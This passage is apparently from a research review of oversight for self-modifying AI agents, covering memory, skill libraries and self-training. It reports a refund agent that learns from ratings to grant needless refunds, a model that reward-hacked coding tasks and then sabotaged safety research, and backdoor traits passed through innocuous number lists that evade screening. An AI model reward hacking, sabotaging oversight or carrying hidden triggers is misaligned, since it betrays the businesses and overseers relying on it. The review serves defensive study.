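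These figures measure how a model acts when given a misleading history, not how often an agent would acquire one. The researchers chose histories in which the wrong action had led to good results. In the customer-service cases, the prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so a model could choose the wrong action by following the prompt literally.

The refund simulation is more informative on that point, because its agent started with an empty memory and built up its own history. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the service agent for 100 rounds. After each round a simulated customer's score and comments went into the agent's memory, and every ten rounds the researchers tried the agent on ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund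 and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. (When the same researchers retrained models, by contrast, safety declined gradually.)

This is one simulated history with ten requests at each check, so there is nothing special about round 60. The ratings came from a model following a script, and it may not rate as real customers would. One script in the paper's appendix, for selling a drone, gives a high score only if the seller lies about the product, so it would reward an agent for learning to lie. The sudden change is still a problem for anyone who reviews memory at intervals. An auditor at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, and the entry that triggered the change recorded a satisfied customer.

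Shao and colleagues also tried telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and to decide for itself. On the malicious-code requests, this reduced attack success from 20.6% to 13.1% and raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. In the hand-written cases, the average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction takes almost no effort to add and seems worth including. But the agent still made harmful choices about half the time in the hand-written cases, so somebody still needs to remove the bad memories.

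### Deleting an entry and everything that came from it

Removing an entry from memory also requires removing whatever the agent derived from it. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant her new door code, and the agent copies it into a stored fact, a summary of the day and, a week later, a profile of her. Deleting her message leaves the code in all three.

In one test of deletion, researchers planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write the memory. After the original messages were deleted in the ordinary way, someone with access to all the files could still recover information about 70 of the secrets. Some of this information was leftover data on the disk, which is bad for privacy but doesn't affect the agent. When the researchers encrypted each item separately and destroyed the keys for the deleted messages, the leftover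 data became unreadable, but 67 secrets still leaked through memory entries the model had derived from those messages.

Agents go on using memory entries derived from information that has since been deleted, corrected or invalidated. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) made such changes to some of the information in six existing memory systems. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained available to the agent, and over 92% of its later actions still relied on invalid information. Their own system first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining information. This reduces the availability of affected entries to 0%, which is guaranteed if the system has a complete record of which entries came from which sources. After deletions, however, it could restore only 22.4% of the entries it classed as repairable on one benchmark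 and 5.1% on the other.

How much has to go depends on how the agent writes its memories. The only safe assumption is that everything the model read while writing an entry may have influenced it. If an entry has f source messages and users delete a random fraction p of all messages, the chance that the entry survives is about

(1 − p)^f

If an entry draws on 100 messages and 1% of all messages are deleted, the chance that none of its sources is deleted is 0.99 to the power of 100, or roughly 37%. Ameur and colleagues found that deleting 1% of the messages wiped out 73.0% of the derived entries when the model summarised whole sessions and read earlier summaries while doing so. When it wrote each entry from only four turns of conversation, the loss was 3.8%. These short entries also led to better answers in their tests, and rewriting the lost entries from the surviving messages restored answer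 quality in both designs. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) also recommends using summaries sparingly, since deleting one message may mean deleting a whole summary. For the retailer, a monthly digest of a thousand conversations is about the worst format, because one bad refund affects the whole digest.

Asking the agent to forget does not work either. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with 135 such requests. To pass, a system had to first store the information, then remove it so thoroughly that indirect questions could not recover it, keep everything else, and still be able to learn similar facts later. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests. Some left the information easy to retrieve, and others deleted far more than the user had asked.

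Even completely deleting the lesson does not reverse the refunds already issued, and the agent may store the thanks and ratings those refunds earned as new evidence for the deleted lesson. Deletion also does not change a model already trained on the memories.

### Going back to an earlier version

Instead of tracing every consequence, overseers can restore the memory as it was before the trouble started. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) added this ability to Google's open-source toolkit for building agents. Whenever the agent writes to its memory, the system saves a snapshot of the whole memory and a short description of what changed. A pointer marks the version in use, and the agent can read only that version. A rollback loads an old snapshot and moves the pointer back to it.

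Users don't know version numbers, so they can ask in ordinary language, for example to undo the update about a trip. The system searches the descriptions by wording and by meaning, merges the two lists, and uses another model to rerank the best candidates. This search is the weak part, as the system's first choice was the right version only 20.5% of the time on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. On a second benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the figure was 33.4% in the results table but 39.4% in the text.

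Restoring a snapshot helped the agent answer as if the later events had never happened, and it worked better than telling the agent to ignore them. Su and colleagues scored answers on LoCoMo by their overlap with the correct wording, from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1 with the full system and 28.9 when it searched for relevant old snippets without restoring anything. It scored 19.3 when given the entire history and told to ignore the later part, and 2.3 when given the instruction alone. The order was the same for the other two models they tried.

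A wrong guess can lose versions the retailer's engineers still need, because the system discards all versions later than the one it restores. They would do better to pick the version by number, which the system also allows. To find the right one, they could run the same few refund requests on a version halfway through the history, then on one halfway through the suspicious half, and so on. This would narrow a hundred versions down to one in about seven steps, provided that the agent's behaviour changed only once.

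Few agents in the research literature can roll back changes to their memory. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and counted 27 with any form of rollback, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information and 200 that deal with writing it. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after a memory has gone bad, or what resources it requires. The counts are estimates from a selection of works, though Ding and colleagues searched specifically for rollback and related topics, which should have raised the rollback count. The counts also don't measure commercial practice. Su and colleagues mention a Google cloud service that already keeps revisions of individual memories and can restore them.

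Keeping old versions also makes deletion harder. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every revision for auditors and only hides outdated ones from normal searches. In such a system, Alice's door code would remain in the archive. When mem0 deletes a memory, it even writes the old text into a history table. One solution, used by Ameur and colleagues, is to encrypt each entry with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying the key of Alice's message then prevents anyone, including auditors, from reading any entry derived from it, even in snapshots and backups.

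### Limiting where a memory can have an effect

A bad memory is easier to deal with if it could only have affected a few people. The simplest way to limit its reach is to give each user or task a separate memory store. If an agent can search only the history of the customer it is talking to, a lesson it drew from one generous refund won't affect how it treats other customers.

Users' memories also have to stay separate when the agent summarises or links them. Ding and colleagues warn against merging entries from different users into a summary that is available more widely than its sources. They add that some systems automatically link related notes, so a search can follow a link from one user's notes to another's. Standard tests would miss this because they check whether the agent retrieved the right content, not whether it was entitled to use it. However, strict separation would also block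 useful sharing, such as the note about the faulty headphones, which comes from one customer and helps the next. A sensible retailer would probably share notes about products but not conclusions about how to please customers.

For a shared store, a lot depends on who can write to it. In Ding and colleagues' scheme, new entries stay in quarantine until they pass a check of their source and authority. Only 87 of the works in their survey deal with validation, and most of those only filter entries at retrieval. Shao and colleagues recommend an automatic safety test of every change before it takes effect. In their refund simulation, running the ten test requests after each new entry would probably have exposed the harmful entry immediately. But it would also have required ten extra model runs per conversation, which a business with thin margins may not want to pay for.

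Quarantine works better if each entry has a record of its origin. *MemLineage* (2026) presents a system that signs these records cryptographically and passes them on to any entry the model derives from earlier ones. The system can then refuse a sensitive action if its justification traces back to an untrusted source. It is designed mainly to defend against outsiders who plant misleading memories, and no such attack succeeded in the paper's simulated tests.

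It is hard to decide what counts as an entry's origin. Ameur and colleagues compared the strict rule, which counts everything the model read while writing the entry, with a narrower one that counts only the three most similar texts. The narrower rule spared many more entries from deletion, but with whole-session summaries it left traces of 13 of the 71 secrets. The strict rule left none, and it is not hard to implement, since connecting their system to mem0 took about 140 lines of code. However, it requires the agent to have no other way to read its memory, because a tool that opens the files directly would leave no record.

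Rules based on a strict record of where each memory came from can be very blunt. Nearly everything a retailer's customer-service agent remembers goes back to something a customer wrote, so banning the agent from acting on customers' words would make its memory useless. The retailer would have to allow some uses and forbid others, for instance by letting the agent rely on these memories for facts about an order but never as a reason for a refund.

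## Changes to a library of reusable skills

An agent can save a lesson about refunds as a note or, in its skill library, as a program that issues the refund. The note affects a customer only if the model reads it and acts on it. An engineer can test the program more directly than the note, by running it on made-up orders. But once the agent calls the program, its steps run without the model checking each one.

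### How Voyager builds its library

In Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal, players gather materials and craft them into better and better tools. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play the game by writing small programs that control its character.

At the start of each cycle, GPT-4 receives a description of what the player is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks have succeeded or failed so far, and proposes a new task that isn't too hard. In a desert, it might propose harvesting cactus before looking for iron. For a task such as making a stone shovel, the scaffold searches the library for the five most relevant programs and puts them in GPT-4's context, along with a list of basic commands and an instruction to write a function general enough to reuse. GPT-4 writes the function, and the scaffold runs it in the game.

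The first attempt often fails. The game may report that the player needs two more sticks, or the program may stop with an error because it refers to an item that doesn't exist, such as an acacia axe. The scaffold adds these messages to the context, and GPT-4 revises its code. A second instance of GPT-4 then checks the player's state against the task to decide whether it is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. If the task isn't complete after four rounds, the agent moves on to another and may come back to this one later.

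Once the verifier accepts the result, the program goes into the library. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and later searches match against the embedding of that description. A program for a harder task can then call the stored one by name.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It was the only agent to make diamond tools, though only in one run out of three, and it never made them without the library. When Wang and colleagues moved it to a new world with nothing in its inventory, it completed four unfamiliar tasks in every run, usually in fewer rounds than it needed without the library. AutoGPT, a different agent, completed none of the four tasks by itself, but with Voyager's library it completed three of them at least once. These results are old, but the last one still matters for oversight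 because it shows that skills, like prompts, can spread to other agents by copying, and so can any faults in them.

Removing the verifier cut the number of items found by 73%. The verifier also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider. A mistake like that only keeps a good program out of the library, but if the verifier wrongly reported success, a faulty program would enter the library and later programs could call it.

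### Skill folders in coding agents

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026. Some newer systems store skills as code, as Voyager does, but many others, including coding agents, store each skill in a folder built around a file named SKILL.md. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a folder typically holds a description of when the skill applies, a procedure, advice on checking the result, and extra files such as scripts and templates. When the agent selects a skill, the scaffold loads the procedure into the context, so a skill folder can contain both a prompt and code.

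People write many of these folders, but agents can too. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that creates its own skills, checks each one before registering it, and patches those that fail. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) reproduces an instruction for a coding agent to draft, test and improve its skills at least three times, grade the tests itself, and save the results to its skills folder without waiting for anyone's feedback.

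Skills that agents write for themselves don't always help. *SoK* (2026) cites SkillsBench, a set of tasks for testing skills, where self-written skills lowered the average success rate by 1.3 percentage points. Only one of five configurations improved. *SoK*'s explanation is that Voyager acted in a restricted world where running a program showed whether it worked, while more open-ended tasks often lack such a check. The retailer's agent also lacks one, because it has only ratings to go by.

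### The refund lesson as a function

Saved as a skill, the refund lesson might look like this:

```python
def settle_complaint(order, message):
    if sounds_unhappy(message):
        issue_refund(order)
        return "We're sorry. Your money is on its way."
    return answer_from_policy(order, message)
```

An auditor can learn more from this function than from a sentence saying that unhappy customers like refunds. The function issues a refund whenever a message sounds unhappy, while the sentence left open how often the agent would act on it. An engineer can run the function on a 45-day-old order in a test copy of the payment system to see what it does. They can also search for `issue_refund` to find every skill that calls the payment function directly.

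But turning the lesson into code removes a safeguard. When the lesson is a note, the model reads it alongside the refund policy and may decide to follow the policy instead. The function's first branch never checks the policy, and the model may call the function because of a description like "settles complaints quickly". If the agent writes its own test, it will probably use the kind of case it learned from, such as an unhappy customer with faulty headphones, and the function will pass. Problems start when the retailer begins sending the same agent complaints about late parcels.

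When skills cause failures, they tend to do so on tasks that look suitable for them. Dong and colleagues ran a coding agent on Claude Opus 4.6 with different skills and without any, and traced 125 failures to particular skills. Only two arose because the skill was meant for a different kind of task. In 86, the skill was on topic but led the agent to get a required part of the work wrong, leave it out, or run out of time. In one task, the agent had to report net exports as a percentage of GDP but left out the multiplication by 100. A reviewer who checked only whether a skill was relevant would have missed nearly all of these failures. The skills came from benchmarks and public collections, and the counts don't measure how often skills fail.

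An automated tool's diagnosis matched the researchers' in 111 of 125 cases when the tool was given pairs of runs that differed only in which skill the agent had, if any. Usage counts are less informative, since agents on a benchmark Li cites used their skills often but didn't benefit much.

### Flawed tools, and sound tools used badly

Shao and colleagues tested what happens when an agent writes a tool for one task and reuses it in another. They built 25 pairs of tasks, each around a different type of security weakness. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to write and store a tool. The second was similar but potentially dangerous; for instance, someone might have tampered with the archive. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether the agent handled the second task safely.

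Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The stored tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In the other 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check that the new task required. Even a perfect scan of the stored tools would therefore have missed nearly half of the unsafe cases.

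The exact rates call for some caution because, with only 25 pairs, a single case changes a model's rate by four percentage points, and the model with the best score was also the judge. The main results don't show how agents without a stored tool handled the second task. A model might well have written equally unsafe code from scratch, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the danger comes from reuse.

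A separate, hand-made case shows how a sound tool can become unsafe when an agent reuses it on different data. An agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical data, the tool missed ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. An auditor could reasonably have approved the tool for customer data, and its code did not change afterwards.

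Agents can also adopt tools written by strangers. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of them, and two models refused one sample each (0.27%). When the prompt told the agent to assess a project's safety first, refusals rose to 69.0% for the most cautious model and 68.5% for another. The instruction is clearly worth adding, but these two models still failed to refuse nearly a third of the samples. Since every sample was malicious, the figures don't show how many good projects agents would reject under the same instruction.

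### Removing a skill that other skills call

Deleting a skill is as easy as deleting a file, until other skills depend on it. Suppose the retailer's agent has written a function that works out how old an order is, and three other skills call it:

```text
check_refund    ──┐
check_exchange  ──┼──> order_age
check_warranty  ──┘
```

`order_age` mistakenly counts only weekdays, so an order from six weeks ago appears to be thirty days old and `check_refund` accepts it. The exchange check is too generous in the same way. But when the agent was writing `check_warranty`, it noticed that the numbers looked too small and multiplied them by seven fifths, so that check is roughly right.

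If an engineer deletes `order_age`, all three checks stop working. If the engineer corrects it, refunds and exchanges come out right but the warranty check goes wrong, because it still multiplies by seven fifths. A pair of headphones bought 300 days ago would appear to be 420 days old, and the agent would reject a valid claim under a one-year warranty. Rolling back the whole library would avoid this but would also remove the later skills. To keep those, the engineer needs a list of the skills that call `order_age` and has to test each one after the repair. If the agent copied the faulty lines into another skill instead of calling the function, that skill won't appear on the list.

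Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, use links between skills to spread warnings. Each skill gets a risk score based on its own record, including failures and missing checks, and the system then raises the score if the skill relies on a risky one:

new risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills it relies on

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly risk passes along the links. If `order_age` has a score of 0.8, `check_refund` has a risk of 0.1 on its own and α is 0.5, the score of `check_refund` becomes 0.45. The scores help an engineer decide which skills to inspect. The system can also add checks to a skill that has not yet failed, and it can merge, repair or retire skills. Cleaning a library this way raised the success rate of agents that search for skills by 0.68 to 2.90 percentage points, a fairly small gain.

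This only works if the links are right. In code, many links are visible as function calls, but a written procedure may rely on another skill without naming it. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) describes a system that infers the links from documentation. In a library of 200 skills, it found no links for 59, and rebuilding the graph does not reliably give the same result. A missing link therefore doesn't prove that a skill is safe to delete.

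Repairs during a task can also hide a fault in the library. *GraSP* (2026) describes an agent that checks conditions before and after each skill runs, and patches only the part of its plan that failed. This saves work, but Song and colleagues point out that fixing one task leaves the stored skill unchanged. *GraphSkillAA* (2026) groups related edits to the library and retests them or rolls them back together. For the retailer, the changes to `order_age` and `check_warranty` would belong in one group.

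*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a dangerous tool that proves useful will stay in the library through every later version of the agent, and calls this an irreversible capability ratchet. That is too strong, since engineers can remove or replace a tool whenever they choose. But each new skill that depends on the tool makes it harder to remove, and an agent that only adds skills will never remove it.

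### Permissions for each skill

How widely a faulty skill causes problems depends partly on who shares the library. Li describes SkillClaw, a system that develops shared skills from many users' interactions. Sharing skills this way carries the same risk as sharing a memory store. Even within a single agent, a skill can do more damage if it can use everything the agent can.

*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes giving each skill a manifest, a list of permissions like the one that comes with an Android app. For each capability, the manifest states whether the system should allow an action, ask the user or refuse. It can also restrict access, for example to files in the current workspace. The retailer could let `check_refund` read orders but not make payments, and require a staff member's approval before `settle_complaint` issues a refund. The system would also have to check permissions across chains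 of calls, because otherwise a skill that can't make payments could call one that can.

Fixed permissions don't determine whether an action makes sense in a particular case. *SkillScope* (2026) therefore allows an action only if it is within the scope of the user's current task and necessary for it. If a customer only asks where a parcel is, this rule blocks a refund even if the skill may normally issue one. The rule could prevent some needless refunds that a fixed thirty-day limit at the payment service would allow. But it depends on correctly judging what the task requires, which is much harder than comparing a date with a limit.

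The agent that writes a skill is a poor choice to set that skill's permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark on which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't. Someone will probably fix missing permissions because they cause visible failures, but unnecessary ones can go unnoticed until a skill misuses them.

### Tests before admission and checks at reuse

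The system can run a skill before adding it to the library. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes three kinds of test: running the skill as its description specifies, trying it on the infrastructure it needs, and feeding it artificial data when live resources are unavailable or too expensive. The refund function would pass all three of these minimum checks because it runs reliably and does what its author intended. To catch the problem, the retailer would need test cases based on its policy, such as an unhappy customer with a 45-day-old order.

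Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, measured the effect of a stricter admission procedure. Their system, EVOLVE, writes small programs that check whether an agent's planned action is dangerous. It merges each new program with a similar stored one where possible, runs the result in an isolated environment, and gives the code and the record of the run to an auditor model. The auditor looks for faulty logic and ten common types of security weakness. If it finds a problem, it repairs the program and checks it again, for up to three rounds. EVOLVE discards programs that still fail.

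The instructions for writing these programs warned against all ten weaknesses, yet with two of the models, more than 20% of the programs had at least one. Auditing and repair cut the share of risky programs from 44.78% to 8.20% on programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% on finance tasks with GPT-4o. These figures rely on a language model's assessments, so Yang and colleagues also asked four security researchers to inspect samples without seeing those assessments. Across three benchmarks, the researchers found weaknesses in 86 of 360 programs (about 24%) before the audit and 26 of 360 (about 7%) afterwards. This is good evidence that an audit is worth having and that some flawed programs remain after it.

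A program can have no security weaknesses and still do its job badly. One of the programs that Yang and colleagues print is meant to protect private data by searching the planned action for phrases such as "bypass security" and "violate policy", which an agent about to leak a file has little reason to write. The retailer's refund function would probably also pass a security audit, since its problem is a bad business rule. No scanner can determine everything an arbitrary program will do.

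Changes to existing skills need tests too. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) stores skills as written strategies, most of which also have a contract that states when the skill applies and what an observer should see if the agent follows it. If the contract's verdict on an attempt disagrees with the outcome, a model proposes a revision. The system accepts the revision only if the new contract matches the outcomes of stored past attempts at least as well as the old one on three measures. With this test, the system accepted 10 revisions and the agent completed 95.3% of its household tasks in AlfWorld. Without it, the system accepted 46 revisions, 9 of which made at least one measure worse, and the agent completed 75.0% of the tasks.

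The model's weights were also changing during these experiments, so the library may not explain the whole difference. The gate applies only to revisions, so the agent can use a new skill immediately, before the skill has a contract that anyone could test. In such a system, the refund function could start issuing refunds on the day the agent wrote it.

The last chance to stop a skill is just before the agent uses it. When Ma and colleagues' agent chose skills only by how similar their descriptions were to the task, it completed 71.9% of tasks. Also checking the conditions in each contract raised this to 89.1%, and adding a model that judged whether each skill suited the task raised it to 95.3%. During training, that model confidently rejected 29.6% of the skills the search found. If that model is unavailable, though, the system goes back to choosing by similarity alone, the method that completed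 the fewest tasks. A retailer would do better to have its agent pass the case to an employee whenever the check before a refund can't run.

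## Changes to the weights, and what reviewers can see of them

An engineer can open and read a refund function in a skill library, but an agent that learns the same lesson by retraining its model leaves no such file. Its prompt, memory and skills can stay the same while the model becomes more likely to offer a refund when it reads a complaint. The model also uses the changed weights for every word it produces, whereas a note in memory has an effect only when the scaffold retrieves it.

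### How SEAL trains on its own writing

Students often rewrite lecture material as notes before an exam. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL to let a language model do something similar. The model turns new information into a self-edit, which is text for it to train on, sometimes with settings for the training, such as how fast the weights should change. A program then carries out the inner update:

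θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

θ stands for the weights before the update and SE for the self-edit. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the text it trains on. θ′ stands for the weights afterwards.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, read passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD and listed what followed from each one. For example, if a passage said that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the model might conclude that construction began around 1924. After the update, the model had to answer questions about the passage from its weights alone, without seeing the text.

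An outer loop of reinforcement learning teaches the model to write better self-edits:

1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. The program trains a temporary copy of the model on each self-edit and tests the copy on questions about the passage. It does this three times per self-edit with different random seeds, which makes 750 small training runs.
3. For each passage, the program keeps the self-edit that led to the best score.
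4. It trains the original model to write self-edits like the 50 it kept, then starts a second round.

The reward in the general version of SEAL is

r = 1 if training on SE improves the model's score on the task, and 0 otherwise.

The passage experiment was stricter, since it rewarded only the best of the five.

SEAL therefore changes the weights both to store the content of a passage (the inner update) and to change how the model writes its future training material (the outer loop). If the retailer used customer ratings as the reward, the outer loop would favour ways of writing up conversations that led to more five-star ratings. An auditor who checked each write-up for factual errors could easily miss this effect.

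The self-edits made a large difference to how much the model learned from a single passage:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and material written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and self-edits, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% |

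The gap between SEAL and GPT-4.1 is about seven questions out of 974, too few to mean much. When the model trained on 200 passages together, SEAL reached 43.8%, compared with 41.0% for self-edits without reinforcement learning and 39.4% for GPT-4.1's material. So most of the benefit in that case came from rewriting the passages rather than from reinforcement learning.

In a second experiment, the self-edit consisted of training settings. A one-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-1B, saw a few examples of a visual puzzle from the ARC benchmark, then chose which variations of them to train on, how many times to go through them and how fast to learn. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its attempts led to a correct answer, compared with 20% beforehand and none when the model only read the examples. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked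 puzzles they knew this kind of training could solve. Such a self-edit is short and fully readable, but a reviewer can tell very little from a learning rate and a number of repetitions about what the model will do afterwards.

SEAL needs a task with known answers to compute its reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. SEAL could then learn from ordinary text, but the same model would write both the training material and the questions that test what it learned.

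### A readable text and a change spread over millions of numbers

Adjusting every weight for each self-edit would be expensive, so SEAL trains a small adapter using a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The formula is

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, a table of numbers with d rows and k columns. B is a table with d rows and r columns, and A is a table with r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than d and k. Multiplying B by A gives a table of the same size as W, and adding the two gives W′, the matrix that the model uses after the update. Training adjusts only A and B and leaves W alone. (The software usually also multiplies BA by a constant, which the formula leaves out.)

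Suppose W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, and r is 32, the rank SEAL used for its passages. W then holds 16 million numbers, while A and B together hold only 256,000, so the adapter takes little storage. But the product of A and B has 16 million entries, almost none of them zero, so adding it to W changes nearly every number in the matrix, and a model has many such matrices.

Changes to the weights are hard to oversee mainly because reviewers can't read in them what the model has learned. The retailer's agent might write a self-edit saying that customers whose headphones fail soon after the thirty-day limit appreciate a quick refund. An auditor can read that sentence, object to it and keep it on file. Training on it then makes small changes to millions of numbers, none of which stands for headphones, thirty days or refunds. The same numbers also help determine how the model answers a question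 about a late parcel. Nobody can tell by looking at them whether the model has learned a fact about headphones or a general habit of giving refunds.

An auditor who reads a stored note knows that the model will read the same words. A self-edit is only the input to a training run, and the model doesn't need to read it again afterwards. Reviewing self-edits would still be a good basis for oversight if reviewers could reliably predict from the text what the model would learn, but the evidence on whether they can is rather discouraging.

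### Safety lost through ordinary self-training

Shao and colleagues tested models from Absolute-Zero, a system in which one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. They compared each model before and after this self-training on four safety benchmarks. HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench measure how often a model responds safely to harmful or risky requests. RedCode-Gen, which they ran only on the two coding models, measures how often a model refuses to write malicious code.

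| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Every score fell, most of them moderately, but the coding models almost stopped refusing to write malicious code. Shao and colleagues emphasise that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. An auditor could have read all the coding problems and found no reason to stop the training.

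These models were not especially safe to begin with, so the results may not carry over to a model with more thorough safety training. The comparison also did not include a model trained for equally long on coding problems written by people. Earlier work that Shao and colleagues cite found that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safety, which may be happening here too. If so, the cause is further training in general rather than the model writing its own problems. But an agent that retrains itself every week would face this risk much more often than a company that retrains its model once a year.

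SEAgent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, showed a similar decline. It finds the steps at which it has been failing and generates increasingly hard practice tasks around them. After training, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of cases on RiOSWorld, a set of risky computer tasks, up from 39.5%. On tasks with phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. The agent refused openly harmful instructions before the training, but afterwards it carried out one to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers on social media.

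Part of this increase could come from greater skill, because an agent can't complete an unsafe task in software it doesn't know how to use. But skill is unlikely to explain the whole change, because a separate measure, a language model's judgment of whether the agent had set out to do the unsafe thing, also got worse in most categories. The results varied a lot between categories. On tasks involving tests meant to keep bots out, the share of unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%, so a reviewer who sampled only those tasks would have concluded that the training made the agent safer.

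### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Sometimes reviewers can see that training data is bad, but the damage spreads much further than they would expect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. According to the abstract, quoted in Willison (2025), the models then responded to questions unrelated to coding by giving malicious advice, acting deceptively and asserting that AI should enslave humans. The effect appeared in a range of models and was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

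Researchers have since reproduced this with other kinds of data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, uses questions about money with answers that are subtly too risky, such as advice to put emergency savings into volatile investments. The first phase of training uses 3,000 of the dataset's 6,000 examples. The researchers then ask the model 56 open-ended questions, up to 1,000 times each, and GPT-4o scores the answers. Answers scoring below 30 count as misaligned.

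Rates of misalignment depend on the cut-off score and on the judge's instructions. A judge prompt in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) starts with the concern that the model might be harmful and requires a score from 0 to 100 even when the judge is unsure, so as not to miss any harmful cases. Such a cautious judge is reasonable for safety work, but its scores are more useful for comparing a model before and after training than for measuring how dangerous it is.

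An auditor who read the insecure code or the investment advice would probably object to it. An agent that trains on its own records is more likely to get such data from its own cheating. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, described a model trained by Anthropic that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. When the company had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. The retailer's agent also earns high ratings in a way the retailer doesn't want, by giving needless refunds. Nobody has shown that this has such broad effects, but a reviewer who judged the records only by the cost of the refunds would miss part of the risk.

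### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Reading the training data doesn't help reviewers when the text has no visible connection to what the model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a second model picks up the trait by training on the data. This happens only if both models start from the same weights.

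Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept a response only if it was a correctly formatted list of whole numbers, so the training data contained no German words. They then trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists. Under some conditions, this copy responded to ordinary prompts in German, including a request for a short story.

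When the teacher was misaligned instead of German-speaking, the student gave misaligned answers to as many as 74.6% of the prompts that contained a certain name. A human reader could study those lists for a long time without finding the problem, and a filter for harmful words would remove nothing.

The requirement for a shared starting point offers some protection when a company trains one model on the output of an unrelated one. It doesn't protect a self-training agent, which is both teacher and student. If the refund lesson is in the agent's context while it writes training material about delivery times, its model might pick up some of the generosity even though the material never mentions refunds. Nobody appears to have tested this in a deployed agent, but in the German experiment the trait also passed from an instruction in the teacher's prompt into the student's weights.

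Safety screening has limits even when a capable model reads the training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found at Anthropic that data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Harmless alone, harmful in a mixture

Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that adding good data can make bad data more effective. In the German experiment, every request to the German-speaking teacher began with the name Michael. A student trained on 5,000 of the resulting lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed those 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for requests with another name or none. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The name had become the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that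 appears only in response to a certain cue.

A student trained on the original 5,000 lists for just as many steps still produced no German, so longer training wasn't the reason. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the data.

Their explanation is that the first student had no way to separate two possible causes. Every list it saw came with both a number task and the name Michael, so it could link the German influence to the task, which the later chat questions didn't involve. The clean lists showed the same task without any German influence, which left the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple statistical model:

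L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

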